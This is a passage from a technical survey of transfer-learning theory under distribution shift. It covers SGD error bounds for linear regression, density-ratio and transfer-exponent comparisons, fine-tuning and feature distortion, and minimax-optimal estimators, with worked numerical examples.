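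Suppose m_eff is 1,000, D_m is 20 and the inputs are Gaussian. With r = 1, about 67,000 effective source examples are enough. If the source variance along one direction that matters on the target is a hundredth of the target variance, r is 100 and the sufficient number rises to 6.7 million. If the source does not vary along that direction at all, r is infinite and the theorem gives no guarantee, because SGD would never move that weight. The "m² rule" therefore holds only when the target's leading directions fall mostly within the source's, as Wu and colleagues put it. Fine-tuning on some target data relaxes this requirement.

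The factor on the right-hand side is large when the source labels have little noise, which weakens the guarantee. For Gaussian inputs, the factor is 4 if the signal and noise in the source labels have equal variance, and 301 if the signal's variance is 100 times the noise's. In the second case, pretraining that meets the theorem's conditions may still have a much larger error than the target run.

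The condition on n_eff is sufficient but not necessary. When T = S, source and target examples are interchangeable, so 1,000 effective source examples do exactly as well as 1,000 effective target examples. The theorem still requires 67,000, because its proof uses a step size small enough to be safe for any S. With good overlap, a larger step size gives the same result with far less data. The theorem shows that a quadratic amount of source data is enough for a large class of problems, but not that pretraining typically needs that much.

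### Comparison with theories based on density ratios

Another approach to covariate shift measures how often the source produces inputs like those in the target. The density ratio at an input x is its probability density under the target divided by its density under the source. Ma, Pathak and Wainwright (2022), in *Optimally tackling covariate shift in RKHS-based nonparametric regression*, study ridge regression on a possibly infinite list of features computed from the input, so the predictor can be a curved function of x. They first assume that the density ratio never exceeds a number B. With d features and a suitable penalty, the target error is at most of order σ²Bd(log n)/n. They also construct a source and target with ratio at most B for which no method has worst-case error below order σ²Bd/n. Reaching the same error under such a shift can therefore require up to about B times as much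 data.

This result is closely related to the bound for SGD. The target average of any squared feature is the source average of that square weighted by the density ratio, so it is at most B times the unweighted source average. Therefore t_i ≤ Bλ_i along every direction, and D is at most B times its value without shift, though it can be much smaller. In the example with 100 directions, B must be at least 100, which allows a hundredfold increase in the noise error, while D gives a 10.9-fold increase.

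The density ratio can also be unbounded even when the shift is harmless for linear regression. Ma and colleagues give the example of a Gaussian source with variance 0.9 and a Gaussian target with variance 1. The ratio grows without limit far from zero, although t/λ is only 1.11. For such cases they require only that the squared density ratio, averaged over source inputs, is at most V². The shift then worsens the error guarantee by about a factor of V², ignoring logarithmic factors. However, the estimator has to weight each source example by its density ratio, capped at a maximum, so the user must know the ratio.

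V² can be misleading in high dimensions because it multiplies across independent directions. For Gaussians with variances 0.9 and 1 along each of 1,000 directions, V² is about 500, while D rises by only 11%. If the target variance along any direction is at least twice the source variance, V² is infinite. (Both theorems also require bounded features, which excludes a linear model with Gaussian inputs.)

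In this theory too, two forms of regularisation that are equally good on the source can transfer differently. One is ridge regression. The other minimises the training error among all functions no larger than the true one, with size measured by the norm that the ridge penalty uses. Without shift, their errors are of the same order. Ma and colleagues construct a sequence of problems with shift in which B grows as n^(2/3). The constrained method's worst-case target error does not tend to zero on these problems, while ridge regression's falls as n^(−2/9), up to logarithmic factors. The best ridge penalty gets smaller as B increases, and the resulting fit is considerably larger than the true function.

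Kpotufe and Martinet replace the density ratio with a transfer exponent, here called κ, which also covers cases where no density ratio exists. The exponent is the smallest κ for which every ball of radius r around a typical target input has a source probability of at least a constant times r^κ times its target probability, where r is measured as a fraction of the width of the whole space. A bounded density ratio gives κ = 0. If the source fills a cube evenly and the target is a flat slice of that cube, κ is 1, the difference in dimension. If some target inputs lie outside the region that the source covers, κ is infinite.

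Their result is for classification. Suppose that the probability of each label changes at most in proportion to the distance between inputs, and that the target is spread evenly over a two-dimensional region. Then n source examples are worth about n^(4/(4+κ)) target examples, up to constants. A million source examples are worth about 63,000 target examples when κ = 1, and 1,000 when κ = 4. The lower bound holds even for a learner that knows both input distributions exactly, so more unlabelled data cannot improve the rate.

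These theories allow curved relations between input and output, but they need the source to cover the target. They also summarise the shift in one number, and Liu and colleagues consider one such number, the transfer exponent, coarse. Wu and colleagues' bound applies to each combination of w*, S and T separately. It does not need the source to cover the target, because a linear relation can be extrapolated.

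Suppose the source inputs are single numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the target inputs are spread evenly between 10 and 11. No density ratio exists, and κ is infinite. For linear regression through the origin, λ is 1/3 and t is about 110, so D is about 331 and the noise error is about 331σ²/n_eff. With enough source data, SGD predicts well on inputs at least ten times as large as any in training. This requires the source and target to share the same best predictor. If the true relation bends somewhere between 1 and 10, the source data don't show it, and the model can be badly wrong on the target however much source data it was trained on.

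## What a little target data changes

After pretraining, the costliest errors lie along directions where the target varies strongly and the source hardly varies. Fine-tuning on target examples corrects these errors first, because the target variances now set the pace of learning. If S and T share eigenvectors, the average gap along direction i after both stages is about

e^(−2γλ_i n_eff) × e^(−2γ_f t_i m_eff) × initial gap

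where γ_f is the initial step size of fine-tuning and m_eff = m/log m. With γ_f = 0.01, 200 effective target examples remove 98% of the gap along a direction with target variance 1, but only 4% along a direction with target variance 0.01.

Fine-tuning also fits some noise in the target labels. As in pretraining, the resulting error is at most about σ²γ_f tr T, so a small step size γ_f limits it. Setting γ_f to zero leaves the pretrained model unchanged, so fine-tuning with the best step size is never worse than pretraining alone.

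### Overlap in the middle of the target's spectrum

Wu and colleagues compare two models. One is pretrained on n source examples and fine-tuned on m target examples. The other starts from zero and is trained only on m₀ target examples, where m₀ is larger than m. Let D₀ be the effective dimension of this target-only run, γ₀ its best initial step size, and m₀_eff = m₀/log m₀. Wu and colleagues bound the noise error as they do for source data alone, using a step size of D₀/(m₀_eff tr T) in both stages, so only the gaps remain to be handled.

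Fine-tuning closes the gap by itself along strong target directions, where t_i is at least

(m₀_eff log m₀_eff × tr T) / (m_eff D₀)

As before, directions that the target-only run does not learn, with t_i below 1/(γ₀ m₀_eff), add no requirement. Pretraining therefore has to close the gap only along the directions in between. The condition on the source data is

n_eff ≥ 4r_mid/(αD₀) × m₀_eff²

where r_mid is the largest ratio t_i/λ_i among these middle directions. Without fine-tuning, the same condition applies to the largest ratio among all the directions that the target-only run learns. The other assumptions and the guarantee itself are unchanged.

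Suppose the target has variance 0.5 along one direction and 0.0025 along each of 200 others. The source has the same variance along the 200 but 0.001 along the first. Let the inputs be Gaussian, m₀_eff = 10,000 and γ₀ = 0.08, so that the target-only run learns all 201 directions. The target-to-source variance ratio along the first direction is 500, and about 330 million effective source examples are guaranteed to match the target-only run without any target data. With 1,000 effective target examples for fine-tuning, the threshold for strong directions is 0.46. The first direction's variance is above that threshold, r_mid is 1, and about 660,000 effective source examples are enough.

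The theorem guarantees this improvement only above a certain amount of target data. In this example, fine-tuning on fewer than about 920 effective examples would put the threshold above 0.5, and the first direction would again count as a middle one. Fine-tuning needs a smaller share of m₀ as D₀ increases. If D₀ is smaller than log m₀_eff, the theorem shows no saving in target data.

### When both kinds of data are better than either

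Wu and colleagues also construct a family of problems in which neither kind of data is efficient on its own. The best predictor has a weight of 1 along the first two directions and 0 along all others, and σ² = 1. For a small number ε, the variances are:

| Direction | Source variance | Target variance |
|---|---|---|
| First | ε² | 1 |
| Second | 1 | √ε |
| The next 2/√ε − 1 | 0 | √ε |

Reaching an excess risk below ε with source data alone takes on the order of ε^−2 examples, because the source data hardly vary along the first direction, where an error increases the target risk the most.

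With target data alone, SGD learns the first weight quickly, but the second is harder. Leaving the second weight at zero would leave an error of about √ε, which is too large, so SGD has to learn it. But SGD learns at the same speed along all 2/√ε directions with the same variance, and it fits noise along each of them. The resulting error is about (2/√ε)/m_eff, and bringing this below ε takes on the order of ε^−1.5 examples.

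With both kinds of data, pretraining learns the second weight and fine-tuning learns the first. The source data does not vary along the useless directions, so pretraining leaves their weights at exactly zero. Fine-tuning uses a step size of about ε, which is large enough to correct the first weight but small enough to fit little noise elsewhere. On the order of ε^−1 log(1/ε) source examples and ε^−1 log²(1/ε) target examples suffice.

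| Data | ε = 0.01 | ε = 10^−8 |
|---|---|---|
| Target only | 1,000 | 10^12 |
| Source only | 10,000 | 10^16 |
| Both | 460 source + 2,100 target | 1.8 × 10^9 source + 3.4 × 10^10 target |

These figures leave out constant factors. At ε = 10^−8, the combination needs about 28 times less target data than training on target data alone. At ε = 0.01, the logarithms cancel the gain, and the break-even point is near ε = 0.0001. The construction also depends on w* having no weight along the directions where the source does not vary, because pretraining could not have found that weight.

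### Simulations with three degrees of overlap

To test the theory, Wu and colleagues simulated regression problems with 200 dimensions. The target variance along direction i is i^(−1.5). The source variances are i^(−2), but the first k are in reverse order, so the strongest target direction has a source variance of only 1/k². The best predictor has a weight of 1 along the first k directions and 1/i along the rest. Every run used its best step size, and the results are averages over 20 repetitions. Fine-tuning started from a model pretrained on 5,000 source examples.

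With k = 5, pretraining alone matched training on the same number of target examples. With k = 10, it was clearly worse, but adding a small amount of target data eliminated the difference. With k = 20, pretraining alone was barely competitive, and fine-tuning needed almost as many target examples as training from scratch.

A rough calculation with the threshold 1/(γn_eff) suggests why. For Gaussian inputs, the upper bound for the two stages holds for step sizes up to 1/(12 tr T), which is about 0.034 here, though the tuned step sizes may have been larger. With a step size of 0.034, the threshold after 5,000 source examples is about 0.05, and pretraining learns four of the first k directions in all three problems. For k = 5, the one remaining direction is just below the threshold, and pretraining still closes about 80% of its gap. For k = 10, the six strongest target directions remain, with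 target variances between 1 and 0.07, and fine-tuning learns most of them quickly. For k = 20, sixteen remain, and the target variance along the last is only 0.016, so fine-tuning has to learn much of the middle of the spectrum from target data.

### Fitting the target data exactly

Fine-tuning in a single pass leaves some error on the target examples. Kim, Kim and Park (2025), in *Transfer Learning for Benign Overfitting in High-Dimensional Linear Regression*, study an overparameterised model that fits them exactly. They first compute the minimum-norm interpolator of the n source examples. They then choose the weight vector closest to that interpolator among all those that fit the m target examples exactly.

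Gradient descent from the source solution ends at the same weights, because each step moves them only within the span of the target inputs. The target data determine the part of the weights that lies in this span. The part perpendicular to it keeps its value from the source solution, whereas it would be zero in a model trained only on the target data.

Kim and colleagues also drop the assumption of a shared best predictor. Let w_s be the source's best predictor and w* the target's. If all inputs are Gaussian with variance 1 along each of p directions, the average excess risk (without the factor ½) of the target-only interpolator is

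(1 − m/p)|w*|² + σ²m/(p − m − 1)

and that of the transferred one is

(1 − m/p) × [(1 − n/p)|w*|² + (n/p)|w_s − w*|² + σ²n/(p − n − 1)] + σ²m/(p − m − 1)

Transfer replaces part of the missing signal with the source's version of it, but it also adds error from the source's label noise. The last term is the same in both formulas because both models fit the noise in the target labels.

When p = 1,000, m = 50, σ² = 1, |w*|² = 10 and |w_s − w*|² = 4, the target-only model has an excess risk of 9.55. Transfer works best with 591 source examples, which reduce the risk to 7.56. With 900 the risk is 13.1, and using more than about 830 is worse than using none. Because the model fits the source labels exactly, their noise causes larger and larger errors in the weights as the number of source examples approaches p.

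Covariate shift can help here. If S = αT with α > 1, the source inputs vary more while the label noise stays the same. The noise that transfer adds then shrinks by a factor of α, and the bias does not change. Kim and colleagues call this case a "free lunch".

In the simulations, each source had 75 examples and the target had 25. Transfer beat the target-only model even when |w_s − w*|² was 0.6 times |w*|². But when the sources also had different eigenvectors from the target, transferring from one of the three gave worse predictions than the target-only model. Cross-validation on the target examples identified this harmful source, so even 25 examples can help a developer decide which source to use.

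In a separate simulation with 50 target examples, pretraining and fine-tuning with SGD began to outperform the target-only model as p grew, but still performed much worse than exact fitting with the optimal number of source examples.

### What fine-tuning leaves untouched

Developers often fine-tune on data that do not come from the target distribution either. For example, they might fine-tune a tumour detector on tissue slides from one hospital and use it in another. *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* (Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry, 2024) examines what pretraining contributes in that case.

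Their theory is for logistic regression, a linear classifier with labels y = ±1 and the loss log(1 + e^(−y wᵀx)). Suppose all the fine-tuning inputs lie in a subspace W. The gradient is a weighted sum of these inputs, so no step ever changes the part of w perpendicular to W. Inside W the loss has a single minimum, and gradient descent with a suitable step size reaches it from any starting point. The final weights are therefore

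w = w_W + (the part of the pretrained weights perpendicular to W)

where w_W depends only on the fine-tuning data. On inputs inside W, a pretrained model and one trained from scratch end up with identical predictions. Pretraining matters only for inputs that lie at least partly outside W.

This is the limit of a long fine-tuning run. In a short run, the model also keeps most of its pretrained weights along directions inside W where the fine-tuning data vary little. The theorem also requires the loss to have a minimum, which excludes data that a linear classifier can separate perfectly. On such data, the weights inside W keep growing, and the pretrained part has less and less influence on inputs that lie partly inside W.

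Cohen-Wang and colleagues conjecture from this theorem that pretraining helps a neural network extrapolate to inputs unlike the fine-tuning data but does not correct biases in those data. Suppose 90% of the cats in the fine-tuning photographs are indoors and 90% of the dogs are outdoors. A model may then rely on the setting to tell them apart and fail where the proportions are reversed, even though the fine-tuning photographs included every combination of animal and setting.

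Effective robustness measures the benefit of pretraining. Among models trained from scratch, accuracy on the fine-tuning distribution predicts accuracy on the shifted one quite closely, and effective robustness is the amount by which a pretrained model exceeds this prediction. The baseline for the first comparison was 78 models trained from scratch on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. Of 55 pretrained models, some were far more robust than the baseline on sketches of the same objects. On ImageNet-V2, a new set of photographs collected to resemble the original, the best had an effective robustness of only 1.8 percentage points. The largest pretrained model had a billion parameters and was trained on two billion captioned images.

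To separate the two kinds of failure, Cohen-Wang and colleagues modified ImageNet in four ways. Two of the shifts required no extrapolation: a colour tint that predicted the label only in the fine-tuning data, and a change in how common each class was. Pretrained models had almost no effective robustness to these. The other two shifts, random tints absent from the fine-tuning data and upside-down images, required extrapolation, and pretraining helped substantially with both.

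Natural shifts mix both kinds. The researchers trained a classifier to tell ImageNet pictures from shifted ones, and used it to split each shifted dataset into pictures that resembled ImageNet and those that did not. For sketches and artistic renditions, pretraining helped much more on the pictures that did not resemble ImageNet. For ImageNet-V2, it helped with neither group, perhaps because its photographs are just harder to classify.

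If pretraining and corrections for bias solve different problems, they should work well together. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested this on satellite images. They trained on images from 2002 to 2012, tested on images from 2016 and 2017, and measured accuracy in the region where the model did worst. Pretraining and retraining the last layer on data balanced across regions each improved robustness, and combining them improved it the most. The two methods corrected errors on largely different images.

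Another experiment used CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs in which 24% of the women but only 2% of the men are blond. A model that learns to recognise blond hair from these data tends to rely on gender. A pretrained model fine-tuned on all of CelebA was hardly more robust than models trained from scratch. Cohen-Wang and colleagues then built a set of just 64 pictures, all of women, pairing each photograph with a copy that differed only in hair colour. The same pretrained model, fine-tuned on these 64 pictures, was accurate and robust, and it worked on men although it had seen none in fine-tuning. Models trained from scratch on such pictures were also robust, but much less accurate.

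Cohen-Wang and colleagues cite a qualification to this rule from Tu and colleagues, who argued in 2020 that pretrained language models can resist a spurious correlation if the fine-tuning data contain a few counterexamples, because these models generalise better from them.

### How fine-tuning can damage pretrained features

Fine-tuning a one-layer linear model cannot change its predictions on inputs orthogonal to the fine-tuning data, but fine-tuning a network with several layers can. The network's last layer, the head, combines the features that the earlier layers compute. A new task usually needs a new head, which starts at zero or at random values. Linear probing trains only the head, while full fine-tuning trains every layer at once. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar et al., 2022) proves that full fine-tuning can make predictions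 worse outside the fine-tuning distribution.

The mechanism appears in a small model, v(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂), where v is the head and b₁ and b₂ form the feature layer. The correct output is x₁ + x₂, and pretraining has found the ideal feature, b₁ = b₂ = 0.71. The fine-tuning inputs vary only in x₁, and v starts at zero. Linear probing raises v to 1.41, which makes the model correct on all inputs.

Full fine-tuning raises v and b₁ together, while b₂ receives no gradient. With very small steps, v² − b₁² stays constant, and training stops when vb₁ = 1, at v = 0.88 and b₁ = 1.13. The model then fits the fine-tuning data perfectly, but its weight on x₂ is vb₂ = 0.88 × 0.71 = 0.62 instead of 1, because the head v adapted to the larger b₁ while b₂ stayed the same.

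Kumar and colleagues prove a general version for noiseless regression with a two-layer linear network. If the network has q features, then at every moment of fine-tuning

√(target error) ≥ √s × [ (c/√q) × min(φ, φ²/|w*|)/(1 + |w*|)² − δ ]

Here the target error is the mean squared error on the target, and s is the smallest variance of the target along any direction. The number c measures how far the pretrained features extend outside the span of the fine-tuning inputs, φ measures how far the head starts from its best value, and δ is the error in the pretrained features. In the example with s = 1, the bound is 0.24 and the actual value after training is 0.38.

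The bound holds throughout training, so stopping early does not help. As δ approaches zero, the target error of linear probing becomes negligible compared with that of full fine-tuning. On the fine-tuning distribution, full fine-tuning has the lower error if the features are imperfect, because only it can adjust them.

The factor φ suggests a remedy, which is to train the head first and then the whole network. Kumar and colleagues prove that this leaves no error on the target when the features are perfect, but they have no such guarantee for imperfect features.

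They tested all three methods on image classifiers under ten distribution shifts. The average accuracies were:

| Method | Fine-tuning distribution | Shifted distributions |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Linear probing | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Head first, then all layers | 85.7% | 68.9% |

Linear probing beat full fine-tuning on eight of the ten shifts. The gap was largest for models fine-tuned on sketches and tested on photographs, clip art and paintings (79.7% against 55.5%). Full fine-tuning won on CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNet-V2, the two datasets that closely resemble the fine-tuning data. It also won on a set of animal pictures when the researchers used a pretrained network with worse features. Even when they used the shifted test data to choose when to stop training, full fine-tuning averaged only 61.3%, against 67.1% for linear probing.

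Measurements of the features support the theory only in part. In the linear model, the features of inputs perpendicular to the fine-tuning inputs do not change. In the real network, full fine-tuning moved the features of shifted images by 0.0167 on average, only slightly less than the 0.0188 for images from the fine-tuning distribution. Training the head first made both changes almost twenty times smaller.

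### Later findings on distortion

Full fine-tuning sometimes transfers better than linear probing. *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025) compares seven fine-tuning methods across six training domains. Linear probing had the lowest accuracy on other domains, at 61%, and full fine-tuning had the highest, at 73%. The other five methods were close to each other. This may be because the pretrained features were worse or the shift was small, conditions under which Kumar and colleagues also found full fine-tuning more accurate.

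Training the head first (linear probing) may also protect the features less than it seems to. *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (Boursier and Flammarion, 2026) considers a task that needs one feature the pretrained network lacks. Linear probing gives the old features the wrong output weights, because those weights have to compensate for the missing feature. Once all layers train together, the output weights must readjust, and this disturbs the old features.

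Boursier and Flammarion propose training the hidden layer much more slowly than the head. They prove that in the limit of an infinitely faster head, an unused hidden unit with very small weights learns the new feature while the others stay in place. A unit with weights a hundredth as large turns about 10,000 times as fast. The number of examples needed is proportional to the number of input dimensions, however many features the network already has. Learning all the features from scratch would take at least that many examples for each one. The proof assumes Gaussian inputs, perpendicular features and a number of input dimensions at least on the order of the square of the number of features.

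Another experiment used 20 known features, one new one, 500 input dimensions and 4,000 examples, with test data from the same distribution as those examples. Training the head first worked well initially, but the test error then rose, and the old features ended up about as distorted as under full fine-tuning. Training the hidden layers slowly gave much better results, as did penalizing movement of the hidden weights away from their pretrained values, though both methods took many more passes over the data.

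The ranking can be different on real images. Kumar and colleagues found that, on their animal images, training the head first beat both using a higher learning rate for the head and adding an explicit penalty.

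## When SGD is the best possible method under shift, and when it is not

When source and target overlap poorly, another method might achieve lower target error than SGD using the same source data and no target labels. Liu and colleagues derive the lowest target error that any method can guarantee and ask when SGD reaches it.

### A limit for every method

A method's worst-case error is its largest expected target error over all problems with given S, T, noise variance σ² and number n of source examples, and with the best predictor w* in a given set. The minimax error is the smallest worst-case error that any method can achieve. A method is minimax optimal if it achieves this error, usually up to constant factors.

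The set of possible w* has to be bounded. Otherwise, with fewer examples than directions, w* could have a huge weight along a direction that the examples miss, and every method's worst-case error would be unlimited. Liu and colleagues use the ellipsoid

m₁(w₁*)² + m₂(w₂*)² + … ≤ 1

where a large m_i forces the weight along source direction i to be small. (Their theorem also allows ellipsoids tilted relative to the source directions.)

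To find a lower limit on the worst-case error, they draw w* at random from inside the ellipsoid. A method's average error over these draws cannot exceed its worst-case error, so any lower limit on the average is also one on the worst case. A Bayesian version of the Cramér–Rao inequality, which limits how precisely anyone can estimate a quantity from noisy data, then bounds the average. For a single direction with |w*| ≤ 1, the result is

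worst-case target error ≥ t/(π² + nλ/σ²)

This section leaves out the factor ½ in the excess risk. The term nλ/σ² is the information in the data, and π² is the information from knowing that w* lies between −1 and 1. With several directions, the bound uses the distribution of w* that makes the problem hardest. The bound holds for any S and T, even when their eigenvectors differ.

In the earlier example, the source has variances 1 and 0.01 and the target has them swapped. If w* has length at most 1, σ² = 1 and n = 100, the bound is 1/(π² + 1) ≈ 0.092, and it holds even for a method that knows S and T exactly. Always predicting zero has a worst-case error of 1.

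### The best estimator for a given S and T

Liu and colleagues' estimator starts from a noisy estimate of w*, the average of yx over the source examples multiplied by the inverse of S. A preconditioner A, which may mix directions as well as scale them, then turns it into an estimate suited to the target. If the ellipsoid is a ball of radius 1, the worst-case error is at most

‖(I − A)ᵀT(I − A)‖ + (c/n) × tr(TAS⁻¹Aᵀ)

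where ‖·‖ is the largest eigenvalue. The first term is the largest possible bias error, and the second is the error from noise. The constant c is 2σ² plus 2α times the largest variance that the signal can have in the source labels, where α is the fourth-moment constant. The expression is convex in A, so standard software can find the best A without getting stuck in a local minimum. The user has to supply S, T, the shape of the ellipsoid and the noise level. Unlabelled inputs from both distributions are enough to estimate S and T.

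If S and T share eigenvectors, the best A multiplies the weight along direction i by

a_i = 1 − τ/√t_i

or by 0 where this is negative. The number τ² is the bias error that the estimator tolerates. The factors therefore follow the target's variances, and the source's variances matter only through τ, whereas SGD's factors follow the source's variances.

In the example, counting only label noise (c = σ²), the best factors are 0.95 and 0.45 without shift. When the target has the variances swapped, they are 0 and 0.5, and the worst-case error is 0.5. The factor of 0 discards the first weight, even though the source data determine it well, because an error in that weight adds at most 0.01 to the target error and the worst possible w* lies entirely along the other direction. Keeping the first weight would add only 0.0001 in noise and would help for most other w*, but it would not reduce the worst-case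 error, which is all the minimax criterion measures.

After 100 steps, SGD with a constant step size of 0.5 has factors of 1.00 and 0.39. Its worst-case error on the swapped target is about 0.53, close to the best possible 0.5, even though SGD doesn't use T. With a step size of 0.05, the second factor falls to 0.05 and the error rises to 0.91.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that Lei, Hu and Lee (2021) had derived essentially the same estimator in *Near-Optimal Linear Regression under Distribution Shift*. Lei's slides describe it in two steps: compress the source data into a statistic that keeps everything a linear estimator needs, then find the linear function of that statistic with the smallest worst-case error on the target. Lei and colleagues report that the estimator is within a constant factor of the best nonlinear estimators for various sources and targets, so Liu and colleagues somewhat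 understate the earlier guarantee when they say it compares the estimator only with other linear ones. The newer result covers every pair S and T, for any n and any number of dimensions.

### Why the upper and lower bounds match

The lower bound is a maximum over random choices of w*, and the upper bound is a minimum over preconditioners. Using Lagrangian duality, which turns a constrained maximum into a minimum, Liu and colleagues prove that the lower bound equals

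minimum over A of: (1/π²) × ‖(I − A)ᵀT(I − A)‖ + (σ²/n) × tr(TAS⁻¹Aᵀ)

The estimator minimises this expression with different constants, so the two bounds differ by at most a factor of π² or c/σ², whichever is larger.

For Gaussian inputs, if the signal's variance in the source labels never exceeds σ², the factor is π², or about 10. In the example, the estimator's guaranteed error is 0.89 and the lower bound is 0.092. If the signal's variance can be 100 times the noise variance, the factor is 602, and the estimator may be far from optimal. Without label noise, ordinary least squares recovers w* exactly once there are as many examples as directions and the inputs span them all. Liu and colleagues' estimator still makes errors in that case because it uses S instead of the covariance of the examples drawn. "Optimal" here means optimal up to constants when the noise level is fixed.

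### When SGD does as well

As a preconditioner, SGD with decaying steps keeps the strong source directions and drops the weak ones. It is optimal if the best A for the target does roughly the same. Liu and colleagues examine this for variances that follow power laws:

- The source variances are λ_i = i^(−a), with a > 1.
- The ellipsoid has m_i of order λ_i^(1−s). The prior smoothness s describes how small w* must be along weak directions. At s = 1, the ellipsoid is a ball. At s = 0.5 and a = 2, the weight along direction 100 can be as large as 10.
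- The target variances t_i are at most of order λ_i^(1+r). From here on, r is the shift exponent. A negative r means that the target can vary much more than the source along weak source directions.

Targets with a bounded density ratio have r = 0, as do Gaussian targets within a fixed Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how different two distributions are) of a Gaussian source. For each r, the condition limits the whole matrix T, so it also rules out strong correlations between source directions in the target. Optimality refers to performance on the hardest target in the class, so another method may still beat SGD on an easier one.

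Suppose a method learns the k strongest source directions and leaves the rest at zero. Ignoring constants, the unlearned signal costs k^(−(r+s)a). If r is below 1/a, label noise costs k^(1−ra)/n. The two are equal when

k = n^(1/(sa+1))

and the error is then n^(−(r+s)a/(sa+1)). Liu and colleagues prove that no method improves on this rate. The best k does not depend on r, so the shift changes how large the error is but not how many directions to learn.

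For a = 2 and s = 1, ignoring constants and logarithms:

| Shift exponent r | Target variances | Error falls as | Examples for an error of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | i^(−2.5) | n^(−5/6) | 250 |
| 0 | i^(−2) | n^(−2/3) | 1,000 |
| −0.25 | i^(−1.5) | n^(−1/2) | 10,000 |
| −0.5 | i^(−1) | n^(−1/3) | 1,000,000 |

The rates for r = 0 and r = −0.25 are the same as those from Wu and colleagues' bound for SGD with the best step size. Liu and colleagues' lower bound shows that any method would need the extra data because of the shift.

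SGD can achieve the optimal rate only if it can reach k directions in one pass. Stability keeps γ below a constant, so SGD learns only directions whose variance is above about 1/n, and there are about n^(1/a) of these. This is enough if sa + 1 ≥ a, or

s ≥ 1 − 1/a

In this range, plain SGD is optimal up to logarithmic factors. For a = 2, the limit is s = 0.5.

If w* can be larger than this along weak directions, plain SGD has too few steps to learn as many directions as the best method. With a = 2, s = 0.2 and no shift, the best method learns about n^0.71 directions and SGD only about n^0.5. Their errors fall as n^(−0.29) and n^(−0.2), the same rates as early-stopped gradient descent and one-pass SGD in the earlier comparison.

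Related results hold for nonlinear predictors. In *Spectral Algorithms under Covariate Shift*, Fan, Guo and Shi (2025) prove that a family of methods including ridge regression and full-batch gradient descent is minimax optimal when the density ratio is bounded, which agrees with the case r = 0. When the ratio is unbounded, these methods may be suboptimal unless they weight the source examples by it. This does not contradict the optimality of SGD for negative r, because Liu and colleagues limit t_i for every i.

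### What momentum adds

With momentum, each step also carries over part of the earlier ones. Liu and colleagues' version keeps a second weight vector that takes longer steps, and computes each gradient at a weighted average of the two vectors. Plain SGD has to keep γ small enough for the total source variance, but the longer step here is limited only by the variance outside a chosen number of leading directions, so it can grow with n.

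From their rules for choosing the parameters, the largest number of directions within reach is about n^((2a−1)/a²), ignoring logarithms. For a = 2, this is n^(3/4), compared with n^(1/2) for plain SGD. With a million examples, that would be about 32,000 directions instead of 1,000. Setting this reach against the best k gives the condition

s > (a − 1)²/(a(2a − 1))

For a = 2, momentum extends the optimal range from s ≥ 0.5 to s > 1/6, which includes the problem with s = 0.2. The preprint's proof omits the factor a from the denominator at one point, but the calculation supports the main text. Liu and colleagues posted the preprint on 13 February 2025, and its listing shows no revision.

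Neither limit on s contains r, so momentum helps for the same reason with or without shift. It lets SGD learn weaker source directions in the same number of steps.

The constants in the theorem are far too large for practical use. For Gaussian inputs with λ_i = 1/i², the permitted step size for plain SGD is so small that even the strongest direction does not qualify as learned under the theorem until n reaches about 2.5 billion. The theorem is useful for showing how the error scales with n. Some of the same researchers have since extended the analysis of momentum beyond squared error. *Accelerating Single-Pass SGD for Generalized Linear Prediction* (Chen, Ding and Fang, 2026) gives the first algorithm that benefits from momentum in a single pass over data for generalized linear models, which include logistic regression, but it assumes no distribution shift.

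### Sudden gains on the target

Language models sometimes improve abruptly on a task with more training, which researchers call emergence. Liu and colleagues show how a similar abrupt improvement can happen in linear regression while the source error falls smoothly.

In their example, w* has length at most 1 and λ_i = i^(−a). The target has the same variance along each of the first d₀ source directions, and its variance falls as a power law after that. To do well, the model needs all of the first d₀ weights. SGD with the best step size learns about n^(1/(a+1)) directions, so it has all of them only when n reaches about d₀^(a+1). For d₀ = 100 and a = 2, this is a million examples. With r = 0 and constants and logarithms left out, the worst-case errors are:

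| Source examples | Directions learned | Source error | Target error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| 125,000 | 50 | 0.0004 | 0.0001 |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.000001 | 0.000001 |

As the number of examples grows from a thousand to a million, the source error falls a hundredfold while the target error stays flat. SGD is optimal here up to logarithmic factors, so a better algorithm would not shorten this plateau by much.

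The gain is less sudden than the word "emergence" suggests. After the plateau, the target error falls as n^(−2/3), no faster than the source error. The plateau is also a worst case, because w* lies along the last direction that SGD learns. If w* had equal weights along all 100 directions, SGD would remove half of the error from unlearned signal by 125,000 examples.

### Who could choose the step size?

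Liu and colleagues write that SGD can be optimal "even in the absence of prior knowledge" about S and T. But the theorem requires a properly chosen step size, and momentum where needed. In the proofs, these choices depend on n, a and s, but not on r. They also depend on ν, a number between 0 and 1 that describes how strongly the target correlates different source directions.

A developer can estimate a from source inputs. Held-out source examples can also help with s, by showing which step size predicts best on the source. Under the right conditions, that step size suits the target too. Learning direction i removes an error of t_i(w_i*)² and adds noise of about σ²t_i/(nλ_i). Both contain t_i, so it cancels, and learning the direction pays if

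λ_i(w_i*)² > σ²/n

whatever the target. If the left-hand side falls steadily from strong directions to weak ones, as it does when w* also follows a suitable power law, a single cut-off is right for source and target alike. The claim that SGD needs no knowledge of the target holds up in this case.

It fails when useful and useless directions alternate, because SGD cannot skip a strong direction to reach a weaker one. Suppose the source has variance 1 along one direction, 0.1 along 20 others and 0.01 along a last one. The best predictor has a weight of 1 along the first and last directions and 0 along the 20 in between. The target is the same except that its variance along the last direction is 1. With σ² = 10 and n = 5,000, treating SGD as a sharp cut-off gives these errors:

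| SGD learns | Source error | Target error |
|---|---|---|
| Only the first direction | 0.012 | 1.00 |
| All 22 directions | 0.044 | 0.24 |

A developer who tunes on source data would choose a small step size and end up with four times the target error. A few hundred labelled target examples would be enough to show that a larger step size is better.

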